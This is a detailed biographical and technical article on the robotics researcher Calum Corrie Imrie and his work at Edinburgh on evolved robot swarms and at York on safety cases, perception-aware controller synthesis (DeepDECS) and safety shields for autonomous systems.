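# Calum Corrie Imrie: Career and Research on the Safety of Robots and Autonomous Systems

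## Career outline and the York programme on safe autonomous systems

Calum Corrie Imrie is a robotics researcher at the University of York in England. He studies how engineers can show that robots and other autonomous systems are safe enough to use. He took a BSc in artificial intelligence and computer science at the University of Edinburgh, according to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Dr Calum Imrie*. He then took a PhD there in robotics and autonomous systems, with a thesis on robot swarms. In 2021 he joined York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which became the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) in 2024.

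The Centre for Assuring Autonomy introduced Imrie as a Research Associate in an interview, *Staff Spotlight Dr Calum Imrie* (3 July 2026). Its staff list, *Our team*, gives his title as "Research and Innovation associate", apparently for the same job. In mid-August 2026, his profile on a website for computer-science conferences, *Calum Imrie*, still listed York as his affiliation, and no later change of post is on record. It also lists him as a member of the programme committee, which selects papers, for the 2024 NASA Formal Methods symposium.

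Imrie told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that he tries to balance fundamental and applied research, a habit he dates to his doctorate. His applied work includes ASPEN, a project on using AI and autonomous systems to look after the health of forests. In June 2025 he and his York colleague Ioannis Stefanakos wrote about a nuclear decommissioning project for the Centre's *Blog*. By July 2026 he and his colleagues had won a Knowledge Transfer Partnership with the assurance company DNV, under a government scheme in which a university and a company recruit an associate to do research inside the company. The associate at DNV will adapt York's assurance methods to AI in the energy sector.

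### From the AAIP to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy

Lloyd's Register Foundation, an international charity, funds the programme. According to the foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, the partnership with York followed from the recommendations of its Foresight Review into robotics and autonomous systems. John McDermid, a York professor who has worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems for almost forty years, has led the programme since January 2018. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's news pages record a launch event in York in July 2018 and, a day later, a call for research proposals with awards of up to £500,000.

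Published figures for the total differ. The Lloyd's Register Foundation lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028 and, on the same page, describes the Centre as a £10 million partnership. York gives a figure of £12 million for the AAIP in its staff list. The sums may cover different periods or contributions, but neither body explains the gap.

Much of the AAIP's work consisted of demonstrator projects, which tested assurance methods on real applications. The Foundation funded all 26 of them, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all*. One led to a report on the legal and regulatory barriers to remote-controlled and autonomous ships in UK waters. Another produced a white paper in September 2021 on how clinicians and AI tools work together in healthcare. The programme deliberately covered a range of subjects because it wanted methods that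 could be used in different industries. That range helps explain why Imrie's work has covered forests, ships and nuclear sites.

York's own researchers worked in parallel on five lines of technical research into the safety of robots and autonomous systems, which they called foundational pillars. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Foundational research pillars* lists Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli as lead researchers on the pillar that produced AMLAS, a staged method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The AAIP published AMLAS in February 2021, the year Imrie arrived.

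The CfAA launched on 3 April 2024 with the same two partners and mostly the same leadership. McDermid became its director. Ana MacIntosh, who had run delivery of the AAIP from 2018 to 2024, became director of strategic programmes, and Habli is research director. Imrie kept the same employer throughout.

### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A thousand trouble-free runs across an empty car park may make an engineer confident in a robot, but they do little to justify trusting it on a pavement outside a school.

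Engineers set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Suppose a small wheeled robot is to carry parcels along the footpaths of a university campus at 2 metres per second. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The claim at the top of the safety case is that the robot is acceptably safe to do this in daylight, on those paths. One hazard is that it hits a pedestrian. To argue that this is unlikely enough, the engineers work out how far the robot travels before it can stop:

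- It needs half a second to react, in which it covers 1 metre.
- Braking at 2 metres per second squared then takes another v²/2a = 4/4 = 1 metre.

The robot needs 2 metres to stop, and the engineers add a margin by requiring its detector to pick out any pedestrian within 4 metres. The claim about pedestrians then rests on smaller claims that people can test. Brake trials on wet and dry paving support the stopping distance, and tests on pictures taken along the actual paths support the detector's range. A survey of the campus shows whether there are blind corners with less than 4 metres of clear view.

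One weak step is enough to make the argument fail. If all the test pictures were taken on sunny afternoons, the safety case does not support deliveries at night, however good the brakes are. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain, or ODD, and much of the difficulty with autonomous machines is that they may end up operating outside it.

Evidence is also hardest to get for the detector. It learned from examples to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, rather than following a rule an engineer wrote, so reading its code provides very little evidence. For such components, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides ready-made patterns for the argument and a process for generating evidence during development. Later AAIP guidance, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems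 in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole machine. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, Hawkins explains that assurance must consider the system, its surroundings and everyone who acts in them. For the parcel robot, that would include cyclists, dogs and students, whether or not they step out of its way.

### Terms from robotics and verification

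A robot's controller chooses its next action based on what the robot perceives. On the parcel robot, the controller receives a report such as "person ahead" and chooses between driving on, slowing down and stopping. The report usually comes from a deep neural network (DNN), a layered model trained on data, which in this research mainly classifies what sensors detect. Even a well-trained DNN is sometimes wrong, so a controller that treats every report as correct will sometimes drive on when it should have stopped. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and Mangal, 2024) presents a way to build controllers that allow for such errors.

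To work out how often things will go wrong, researchers need a model with probabilities in it. The simplest is a Markov chain, which represents a system as a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Let the parcel robot have three states: travelling, arrived and crashed. In each minute of travel it has a probability of 0.1 of arriving and 0.001 of crashing, and otherwise (0.899) it is still on its way. The probability p that it eventually arrives then satisfies

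p = 0.1 + 0.899p, which gives p = 0.1/0.101 ≈ 0.990.

Probabilistic model checking automates this calculation. A program takes a probabilistic model, often far too large to solve by hand, and calculates whether it meets a formally stated requirement, such as "the robot arrives without a crash with probability at least 0.99". The robot just passes, at 0.9901. If the chance of a crash in each minute were 0.002 instead of 0.001, p would drop to about 0.980 and the robot would fail. The calculation is exact for the model, but whether it holds for the real robot depends on the 0.001, which somebody has to estimate from tests. A small error in that estimate can turn a fail into a pass.

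Some controllers are trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The parcel robot might earn points for quick deliveries and lose them for collisions. But the agent may have to collide with things to learn that collisions are penalised, and even after training nobody can be sure what it will do in a situation it has not met. One response is shielding, which restricts or replaces the agent's actions at run time when they fail a safety check. If the learned controller picks "forward" with a pedestrian a metre away, the shield substitutes "stop".

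The remaining terms concern groups of robots. Swarm robotics is the use of many simple robots that follow local rules and together do what none could do alone. Imrie compares them to ants, which find food by following one another's scent trails. The drawback is emergence, which is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and is hard to predict from the parts. For example, if every parcel robot on the campus follows the sensible rule "wait for any robot on your right", four robots that reach a crossroads together, one from each side, will all wait forever. Testing one robot at a time would never reveal this fault.

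### Publications and collaborators

York deposits its researchers' papers in White Rose Research Online. On 9 February 2026, the repository's page *Items where authors include "Imrie, Calum Corrie"* listed four journal articles and five conference papers, all from 2023 to 2025. A tenth item was added a week later, Vazquez Flores, Imrie and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, a paper for that year's conference on self-adaptive software. It describes a way to extend a system's probabilistic model when the system meets conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD), so that its behaviour can change and still have a calculated guarantee. The results are preliminary.

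The repository leaves out much of Imrie's work, including everything from Edinburgh. The computer-science bibliography dblp goes back further, to 2017, and had 25 records under *Calum Imrie* in November 2025. Several of these are preprints or reprints of the same paper, so the records cover 18 separate works. Adding the 2026 paper and one journal article that only the repository lists brings the total to 20.

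The table counts the co-authors who appear on three or more of the 18 works in dblp.

| Co-author | Works with Imrie | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Radu Calinescu | 12 | Verification, controllers and safe RL; most of the York work |
| Simos Gerasimou | 6 | Safe RL, code for automated driving, verification of robots |
| Corina Păsăreanu and Ravi Mangal | 3 (the same three) | Systems with unreliable perception |
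| Daniel Bethell | 3 | Safe RL |
| Genaína Nunes Rodrigues | 3 | Controllers; social, legal and ethical requirements |
| Sinem Getir Yaman | 3 | Unreliable perception; social, legal and ethical requirements |
| J. Michael Herrmann | 3 | Swarms and self-organising robots, at Edinburgh |

Calinescu, a York professor who was a technical co-lead of the AAIP, co-authored 12 of the 15 works from Imrie's time at York. Calinescu's group develops methods for the formal verification of autonomous systems, which uses mathematical proof or exhaustive calculation to show that a system meets its requirements. Imrie's papers focused much more on formal verification after 2021. Herrmann co-authored all three Edinburgh papers but none since.

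Imrie is first author of four of the 18 papers, two from Edinburgh and two from York. The two York papers are a 2024 paper on Aloft, a testbed for drone controllers, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The author lists do not show what each person contributed, but other people led the remaining York papers, so credit for their methods belongs to teams that included Imrie and often Calinescu.

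Habli is connected to Imrie through the programme and its methods, but on the evidence they are colleagues and not co-authors. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Dr Ibrahim Habli* describes him as one of the AAIP's academic leads, and he wrote AMLAS with Hawkins, Calinescu and three others. Imrie's AMLAS-RL, which Hawkins also co-wrote, builds directly on AMLAS. dblp lists no joint paper by Imrie and Habli up to November 2025. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Proma and colleagues, 2026) lists seven authors in its April version, and Habli is not one of them. Both men are interested in RL. White Rose Research Online's *Items where authors include "Habli, Ibrahim"* includes a 2018 workshop paper with John Bragg, "What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?", and a 2020 paper on RL for the treatment of sepsis, both from before Imrie came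 to York.

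## Doctoral research on robot swarms at Edinburgh, to 2021

In his doctoral research, Imrie studied how much a group of very simple robots can do by exchanging small amounts of information with their neighbours. All the robots were simulated, and he calls them agents. In his thesis, *Robustness of Interaction Control in Robot Swarms* (2021), he sets out four questions:

- How does a swarm's behaviour change when it has more choices?
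- Can a process borrowed from nature guide a swarm if the agents do nothing but interact?
- How many different patterns and behaviours can one system produce?
- How far could real robots use such systems?

Michael Herrmann supervised the thesis, with Katrin Lohan as second supervisor. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid for it through the Centre for Doctoral Training in Robotics and Autonomous Systems (CDT-RAS), which Edinburgh runs with Heriot-Watt University. Herrmann was also a deputy director of the centre's first programme, according to CDT-RAS's *Annual Review 2021/2022* (2022).

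Some of the doctoral work was more applied. Imrie told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that his projects at Edinburgh included AI-enabled mealworm farms. He did not explain what the AI did, and his thesis does not cover the project.

### Too much information in a foraging swarm

In the first study, Imrie tested the effect of extra choices by putting 100 agents in a circular arena of radius 2.5, where they had to gather energy from between one and eight circular sources. Each source had a radius of 0.5 and was centred 1.5 from the middle of the arena. The sources were identical, never ran out and could supply any number of agents at once. An agent at the exact centre of a source gained 0.3 units of energy per time step, and the gain fell to zero at the edge. Agents also used 0.05 units per step, plus a small amount for moving. One source covers 4% of the arena and eight cover 32%, so one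 might expect extra sources to make the task easier.

Each agent's controller was an Elman network, a small neural network that feeds its previous internal state back into itself and so has a short memory. It had 11 inputs:

- Four distance sensors faced front, back, left and right. Each gave a stronger reading the closer the nearest source in its quarter was. Their range was 10, twice the width of the arena, so an agent could detect sources wherever it was.
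- Six inputs carried signals from other agents within a distance of 0.5, sorted by the direction they came from.
- One input gave the agent's latest gain or loss of energy.

The network's three outputs changed the agent's heading, its speed and the signal it sent, which was a number between −1 and 1. Imrie did not assign the signals any meaning, so any use for them had to evolve.

The networks improved through an evolutionary strategy, which keeps the better performers and makes altered copies of them, and did not learn during an agent's lifetime. After 4,000 time steps, every agent with more energy than the average survived. An agent below the average survived with a probability equal to its energy divided by the average, so one with 60 units of energy in a swarm averaging 100 units had a 60% chance. The survivors then produced offspring until the swarm was back to 100 agents, and survivors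 with more energy were more likely to become parents. Each offspring inherited its parent's network with random changes to some of the weights. Imrie gave weaker agents a chance to survive because the agents had to share a way of signalling, and he expected that replacing most of them at once would destroy it.

He ran each set-up five times, for 200 generations each time. He acknowledges that five runs are few and attributes this to limited computing power.

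With one source, the agents learned to travel to its centre and stay there. With two, the energy they gathered dropped sharply because they kept moving back and forth between the sources. With more, they cycled through the sources. Some swarms never slowed down, while in others the agents paused in a source before drifting to the next. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and it is an example of the emergence that Imrie later proposed to monitor in working systems.

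With the thesis's parameters, the shuttling could use up everything an agent gained. An agent resting at the centre of a source makes a net gain of 0.25 units per step. Two sources lie opposite each other with their centres 3 apart, so an agent that shuttles between the centres at full speed is inside a source for only a third of the way. It gains an average of 0.15 units per step there, or 0.05 over the whole trip, which is less than the 0.0525 it uses per step. The real agents did somewhat better because they slowed down near the centres.

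According to Imrie, an agent in one source still detected the others, and those readings drew it away. The energy input should have kept it there, but any positive gain seemed to be enough for the networks. He adds that this explanation is incomplete, because the source an agent was in gave the strongest reading.

Swarms gathered more energy when Imrie switched off signalling between agents, whatever the number of sources. When he switched it off after 200 generations of evolution with it on, performance fell at first, which suggests that the agents had come to rely on the signals. After another 200 generations, performance was better than before the change. When he instead introduced signalling late, performance dropped and never fully recovered.

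Imrie also moved trained swarms into arenas with different numbers of sources. Swarms that had evolved with three sources did best on average, while those that had evolved with one did poorly because they had never had to deal with more than one reading.

Up to this point only the networks had evolved. Imrie next let the range of the distance sensors evolve too, changing it by up to 2 units in each offspring. Starting from a range of 10, the swarms gathered more energy than before, but extra sources still hurt them, and the swarms that ended up with shorter ranges did better. He then started the range at 1, with these results:

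| Sources | Evolved sensing range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One | Just under 5 | The agent can always detect the source |
| Two | About 1 | The agent rarely detects both sources at once |
| Three or more | Close to 0 | The agent has almost no distance sensing |

These swarms gathered the most energy of any in the study. With three or more sources, the agents navigated using only their neighbours' signals and their own energy gains and losses.

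The result supports the idea that the agents had too much information for their simple networks to handle, but it depends on the set-up. Swarms that started with a range of 10 did worse than those that started at 1, so evolution does not reliably find the best range. Crowding may also have helped. Imrie points out that 100 agents with a signalling range of 0.5 probably covered the whole arena at the start, and a sparser swarm might have needed its distance sensors. The sources were also deliberately identical, so an agent lost nothing by ignoring all but one. If some had been richer, seeing them might have been worth the confusion.

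Imrie, Herrmann and Olaf Witkowski published the experiment, which extends Witkowski's earlier one-source model, as *The paradox of choice in evolving swarms* (2021) at the evolutionary computing conference GECCO. The title refers to the idea that having more options can lead to worse decisions. Talamali, Saha and Marshall reported a related effect in *When less is more* (2021), where a swarm of robots monitoring a changing environment adapted better when the robots had a shorter communication range. Imrie's agents lost their distance sensing instead, but in both cases a swarm did better with less information.

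### Turing patterns in simulated Kilobots

The other two designs in the thesis need no learning. One uses reaction-diffusion equations, which describe how substances react with each other as they spread. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that two such substances could form regular patterns by themselves, which might explain markings such as the stripes on fish. One substance, the activator u, makes more of itself and of the other, the inhibitor v, which suppresses u. If v spreads faster, it surrounds each patch of u and stops it growing, and the result is a stable pattern of spots or stripes. Imrie used these equations:

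rate of change of u = Dᵤ × (diffusion of u) + λu − αu² − (1 − α)u³ − v

rate of change of v = Dᵥ × (diffusion of v) + u − v

Dᵤ and Dᵥ set how fast each substance spreads, and λ sets how strongly u produces itself. Setting α to 1 favours spots, while setting it to 0 makes stripes easier to form.

In a swarm, each robot stores its own values of u and v and sends them to its neighbours. To calculate the diffusion of u, it adds up the differences between its neighbours' values and its own, so it does not need to know where any message came from. Suppose a robot whose u is 0.04 receives 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03. The differences are 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, which add up to 0.02, so diffusion raises its value.

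The method suits the Kilobot, a small, inexpensive robot that moves by vibrating and sends infrared messages to others within about 10 centimetres. It cannot tell which direction a message came from. In *Self-organisation of Spatial Behaviour in a Kilobot Swarm*, Imrie and Herrmann (2017) tested the method on 225 simulated Kilobots, usually in a 15 × 15 grid. They presented the paper at the Living Machines conference at Stanford. Some messages got lost in the simulation, and the robots had to round each value to one of 256 levels. In one run u never rose above 0.078, which left only about 20 levels above zero for its values. Patterns still formed, and in one run curved stripes had settled by step 4,000 and were still there at step 600,000.

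The Kilobots then used the finished pattern to decide how to move:

- **Clusters.** Robots with a value of u above a threshold became active. The others wandered about, cutting their motor power by 10% for each message from an active robot and raising it by 10% for each message from another wanderer. They therefore slowed down and gathered around the active robots.
- **Stripes.** Robots with low values wandered until they came near others, then slowed down, which divided the swarm into separate groups. In the run the paper shows, one stripe curved and left little room for a second.
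- **Rings.** Active robots turned left when they heard another active robot and otherwise mostly went straight on, so each spot opened out into a loose ring. The others then filled the gaps. Spots near the walls usually produced half-rings or clumps.

In the thesis, Imrie also tried the equations on agents that moved while the pattern was still forming. The agents gathered into spots, but stripes were harder because every movement changed which agents were neighbours. Swarms of up to 500 agents failed to make stripes in a square 7 units wide and came closer in one 5.4 units wide, where each agent had more neighbours. Imrie then gave each of 450 agents a sensor that could detect only whether it was at one of three marked points. This was enough for most of the swarm to form a bridge connecting the points.

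### Spreading out by moving to the midpoint

The last design spreads a swarm evenly over an area. In its simplest form the agents are on a line, and each moves towards the midpoint of its two neighbours. An agent at 0.2 with neighbours at 0 and 1 heads for 0.5. Imrie measures how far the swarm is from an even spread by adding up the squared distances from these midpoints:

E = Σ (xₙ − (xₙ₋₁ + xₙ₊₁)/2)²

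Here xₙ is the position of agent n, and the agent in the example adds (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09 to the total. To reduce the total, an agent also has to take account of its neighbours' neighbours, because its own move shifts the midpoints for its immediate neighbours. Imrie proves that the agents always end up evenly spaced if their steps are small enough and the ends of the line are joined into a loop.

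Large swarms take a long time to adjust. The slowest part of the adjustment has a rate proportional to 2(1 − cos(2π/N))² for N agents, which is 0.0359 for 12 agents and 0.0023 for 24, so doubling the swarm makes this part about 15 times slower. Imrie describes the increase in time as exponential, but his formula gives an increase of roughly the fourth power of the number of agents, which is slower than exponential growth as swarms get larger.

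On a flat surface an agent can have many neighbours at different angles. For each one within its communication range, it places a virtual partner on the opposite side, at the limit of the range, and moves towards the midpoint between the two. With a range of 0.15 and a neighbour 0.05 to its left, it places the partner 0.15 to its right and heads for a point 0.05 to the right. This push away from the neighbour weakens with distance and disappears at the limit of the range, so the agents tend to stop while they can still communicate.

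Imrie compared this with Boids, Craig Reynolds's 1987 model of flocking. He kept only the rule that makes agents move apart and called the result "Boids lite". In his version the push gets stronger with distance, so agents about to lose contact push each other away hardest. He started 50 agents close together in the middle of an arena of radius 1 and ran each test ten times. He plotted coverage, the share of the arena within range of at least one agent, over time but did not state percentages.

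| Communication range | Midpoint rule | Boids lite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | Covered the arena faster | Slower, possibly because of trouble at the walls |
| 0.15 | Stopped spreading earlier, with agents in contact | Covered much more, but agents lost contact |

At a range of 0.15, neither rule could have covered the whole arena, because the 50 circles have a combined area only 1.125 times the arena's, which is too little once they overlap. Boids lite came closer to full coverage, but its agents ended up with no neighbours even within 1.25 times their range. A swarm that has to pass messages along therefore needs the midpoint rule, while one that only has to observe as much ground as possible would do better with Boids lite at short range.

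The midpoint rule also needs tuning near walls. An agent detects a wall as a single point, which many neighbours can outweigh, so Imrie added a setting for how much the wall counts. At 0.4 the agents spread well. At 0.1 the wall repelled them too strongly, and at 0.8 their neighbours pressed them against it. The right value depends on how many neighbours an agent will have, and the agent does not have that information in advance.

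The same rule can make a swarm surround an object, if the agents know their own positions and where the object's centre is. Twelve agents formed a ring halfway round a circle of radius 0.5, and twelve more completed it. Imrie suggests using this to contain oil spills.

### Untested on physical robots

Imrie did not test any of the three designs on physical robots. For the Kilobots, the first obstacle is battery life. Imrie and Herrmann estimate that straight stripes would take about two hours to form, while a Kilobot typically runs for 20 minutes. However, the robots would be moving for only part of the two hours.

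Agents that follow the midpoint rule need to know the distance and direction of every neighbour, and in the simulations they measured both without error. For a first trial, Imrie suggests the E-puck, a small robot that can work out distance and direction from the messages it receives, or the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers can run their software on real robots. Such a trial would show how large the measurement errors can be before the agents are no longer evenly spaced.

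The foraging result is the hardest to apply to real robots, because a robot cannot evolve a new sensor range while it is working. Its designers would have to set the range beforehand, and the best range in the simulations depended on the number of sources.

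## Controllers that allow for mistakes in machine perception, 2021 to 2025

Some of Imrie's first work at York came from Safe-SCAD, an AAIP project on cars with Level 3 automation. These cars drive themselves in some conditions but may need the driver to take over, and a driver who has been reading or using a phone may respond too slowly. The project's prototype monitors the driver's eye movements, heart rate and skin response, and collects data about the car. A DNN uses the data to predict how the driver would respond to a request to take over, and a controller decides whether to issue a visual alert, a sound or a vibration.

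Lu Feng of the University of Virginia led the project, with Corina Păsăreanu of Carnegie Mellon University and Calinescu as co-investigators, according to the University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*. The team tested the prototype in a driving simulator in Virginia. Imrie, who was not an investigator, was second author of the paper on DeepDECS, the method that produced the project's controller. Calinescu explains in *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* that Safe-SCAD developed the method jointly with AAIP researchers who worked on the safety of decision-making. Imrie's GitHub account hosts the method's website.

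### How DeepDECS builds a controller

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, introduced DeepDECS, and the 2024 journal paper expanded on it. The method starts from a trained DNN, a set of test data, a list of requirements and a Markov chain that assumes perfect perception. It then has three stages:

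1. Measure how often the DNN makes each kind of mistake.
2. Add those mistakes to the Markov chain.
3. Search for controllers that meet the requirements in the new chain.

The main example is a robot that carries goods through a warehouse. At each waypoint, another robot is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. A DNN predicts whether they will collide, based on the other robot's relative position, speed, heading and rate of turn. The controller then either sends the robot on or makes it wait 5 seconds and check again. The robot must avoid a collision with probability at least 0.9. Collisions cause damage and delay but are not catastrophic.

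**Measuring the mistakes.** DeepDECS applies one or more automatic checks to each prediction. A confidence check passes if the DNN, after calibration, gives its answer a probability of at least 0.8. A robustness check passes if no small change to the input would change the answer. Neither check proves that a prediction is right, but predictions that pass are right more often. Calinescu and colleagues give these results for the confidence check on 49,000 test inputs:

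| True situation | Confidence check | DNN predicts collision | DNN predicts no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| On a collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| Not on a collision course | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Not on a collision course | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The DNN is right on 95% of the 28,843 inputs that pass and on only 56% of the other 20,157. A controller that has the result of the check can therefore rely more on the first group. The formula for the error probabilities is

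p(k, k′, v) = C(k, k′, v) / N(k)

Here k is the true situation, k′ is the prediction and v is the result of the check. C is the number of test inputs with that combination of k, k′ and v, and N(k) is the number of test inputs whose true situation is k. The DNN predicts the collision and passes the check for 2,302 of the 5,621 inputs on a collision course, so the probability of this combination is 2302/5621, or about 0.41. The other three probabilities for a collision course are 0.03, 0.50 and 0.06.

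The journal paper's worked example does not follow this formula. It divides 2,302 by 2,482, the number of collision-course inputs that passed the check, and gets 0.93, which is the DNN's accuracy on those inputs. If the Markov chain used such figures, the four probabilities would add up to 2. The software takes the raw counts as input, so the slip may not have affected the results.

In the original chain, the controller can observe whether the robots are on a collision course. DeepDECS keeps this fact in the model, because it determines whether a collision happens, but gives the controller only the DNN's prediction and the result of the check. For example, the probability that a nearby robot is on a collision course and the DNN misses it with high confidence is 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.008.

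**Searching for controllers.** With one check, there are four combinations of prediction and check result, and a controller needs a probability of waiting for each. Trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives 11⁴ = 14,641 controllers. For each one, the probabilistic model checker PRISM calculates the probability of a collision and the average journey time. The search discards controllers that break the 0.9 requirement. The engineer then chooses from the Pareto-optimal set, which contains the remaining controllers for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

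Two simple controllers show the trade-off. The figures below are calculated from the counts above and the paper's timings, with a collision counted only if the other robot is still there.

| When the robot waits | Collisions per move | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the DNN predicts a collision | 2.8% | 12.3 seconds |
| Also when a "no collision" prediction fails the check | 1.2% | 14.0 seconds |

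The second controller is safer partly because it waits more often. But if a controller without the check waited equally often, by stopping at random after some "no collision" predictions, it would still collide on about 2.5% of moves. So the check cuts collisions by about half for the same delay.

### Results for robots and drivers

The team compared DeepDECS controllers with the best controllers possible under perfect perception. The table gives the average distance between the two sets, as reported in the preprint by Calinescu and colleagues. Lower values are better, and the two columns use different scales.

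| Checks used | Robot collisions | Driver attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300.16 |
| Confidence only | 0.14 | 48.35 |
| Robustness only | 0.13 | 77.85 |
| Both | 0.11 | 40.78 |

Most of the improvement came from adding a first check. Which check worked better depended on the application.

In the driver application, the DNN classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among the eight combinations of three alerts. Over a 45-minute trip, it must keep a measure of risk to at most 100 and a measure of nuisance to at most 6,000. There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so the team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. This search took five hours on five processors, while the robot search took less than an hour on a laptop.

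The team also designed controllers on the assumption that the DNN was always right. In the driver application, none of these were expected to meet both limits. In the robot application, only two were expected to meet the 0.9 requirement, and the results predicted for these controllers differed from their actual results.

Running the checks during operation took between 0.2 and 110.2 milliseconds per prediction. Even the upper figure is far below the 30 seconds that a United Nations regulation allows a Level 3 car to detect that its driver is unavailable.

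For the robot, the team also ran the chosen controllers in a simulator, for 100 journeys at each of three lengths. The results got closer to the model's predictions as the journeys lengthened, up to 10,000 waypoints. This supports the calculations, but the DNN's training and test data came from the same simulator, so the experiment could not reveal differences between the simulator and a real warehouse. The driver data came from people in a driving simulator, but in the paper the team evaluated the resulting controllers only by calculation.

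### What the guarantee depends on

Calinescu and colleagues prove four theorems about the method:

- The new Markov chain is valid, and the controller's choices in it do not depend on the true situation, which the controller cannot know.
- Any result that a controller can achieve with the DNN is also achievable with perfect perception. If no controller meets the requirements with perfect perception, there is no point in looking for one that uses the DNN.
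- The reverse is false, because infinitely many perfect-perception controllers have no equivalent that uses the DNN.
- Adding another check never makes the best available controller worse. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, since the controller can do the opposite of what it suggests, and the controller can ignore a random one.

The last theorem treats the error probabilities as exact, but they are estimated from test data. Every extra check divides that data into smaller groups, which makes each estimate less certain. The 0.032 above comes from 180 of 5,621 cases. DeepDECS uses only that single value, although a standard 95% confidence interval for it is about 0.027 to 0.037.

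The test data must also match the system's operational design domain, which can change over time. In the paper's example, an outdoor vision system is trained in summer and then has to work in snow. The paper is unclear about the robot's own test data. It describes the test set as 20% of 20,000 simulated cases, which is 4,000, but its example uses 49,000 and does not explain where they came from.

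Finally, the Markov chain has to describe the system correctly. In the robot's chain, every look is independent of the last, but a real DNN that raises a false alarm because of something in the scene may well raise it again 5 seconds later. The robot could then wait much longer than predicted.

The printed chain also contains an error. It records whether the two robots are on a collision course but does not clear the record when the other robot leaves. If the robot waits because of a real threat and then finds the way clear, the chain counts its next move as a collision. This makes controllers look less safe than they are and could change which ones rank best. A guarantee calculated from the chain cannot reveal this kind of error.

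### Adapting to changed conditions

Calinescu and colleagues suggested that future versions should monitor a system's surroundings and update its controller. Fan and Lin built such an extension, SADeepDECS, at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in China without Imrie's involvement, and described it in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025).

SADeepDECS regularly measures the DNN's accuracy on the latest 1,000 inputs. If accuracy falls below 90%, or the robot breaks its safety or time limit, the system retrains the DNN using its recent mistakes. It then measures the new error rates and searches for a new controller. A second copy of the perception component keeps the robot working in the meantime.

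In one of their examples, the calculated probability of avoiding a collision was 93.51% with the original error rates. After conditions changed, the DNN missed 92% of real collision courses and the probability fell to 78.78%. Both figures appear to include the error described above, since a hand calculation reproduces them if it counts moves made after the other robot has left. Without those moves, the probability falls from about 98.7% to 79.1%, a larger drop than the published one.

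Fan and Lin then simulated about 150,000 moves in each of two experiments, one with inputs from a much wider range than the training data and one with inputs that drifted over time.

| Method | Safety, wider range | Safety, drifting inputs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADeepDECS | 90.5% | 91.3% | 11.9 to 12.0 |
| No retraining | 78.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 |
| Random guessing | 81.2% | 84.1% | 14.3 to 14.4 |

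Random guessing was safer than the outdated DNN, probably because it made the robot wait more often, as the longer times suggest. SADeepDECS met the 90% safety requirement on average, but not necessarily at all times, because the robot relies on an outdated controller until the system has detected the change and finished the repair. The original DNN was deliberately trained poorly, on data from one small region of the possible inputs, so the gain might be smaller for a well-trained one. The system also needs the correct answer for each input to measure accuracy. A simulator can supply it, but when a real robot stops for a predicted collision, there may be no way to check whether the prediction was right.

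### A shield for uncertain positions

Imrie and his colleagues also worked on an experimental system that steers aeroplanes along taxiways using camera images. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a case study for the 2023 Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV), they replaced the camera and DNN with a table of error probabilities and calculated how safe the whole system was. Unlike in DeepDECS, they analysed an existing controller, and they also calculated confidence intervals for the probabilities.

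Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used the same taxiing system to test a shield. Imrie was joint first author with William Scarbro of Colorado State University. Instead of trusting one estimate of the aeroplane's position, the shield considers a set of positions where it might be. It works as follows:

1. Before operation, a program assumes perfect perception and calculates the risk of each action in each position. The risk is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe position within a fixed number of steps after taking that action. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a chosen limit, λ.
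2. A statistical method called conformal prediction uses images with known positions to adjust the DNN's output. The DNN then gives a set of positions that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.
3. During operation, the shield allows only the actions that are acceptable in every position in the set.

Suppose the set contains "left of centre" and "centre". If going straight or right is acceptable from the first, and all three directions are acceptable from the second, the shield blocks only a left turn. If the set also contains "right of centre", where turning right is unsafe, the aeroplane can only go straight. If the DNN's prediction is very uncertain, the shield may block every action, and the system then has to stop or hand control to a person.

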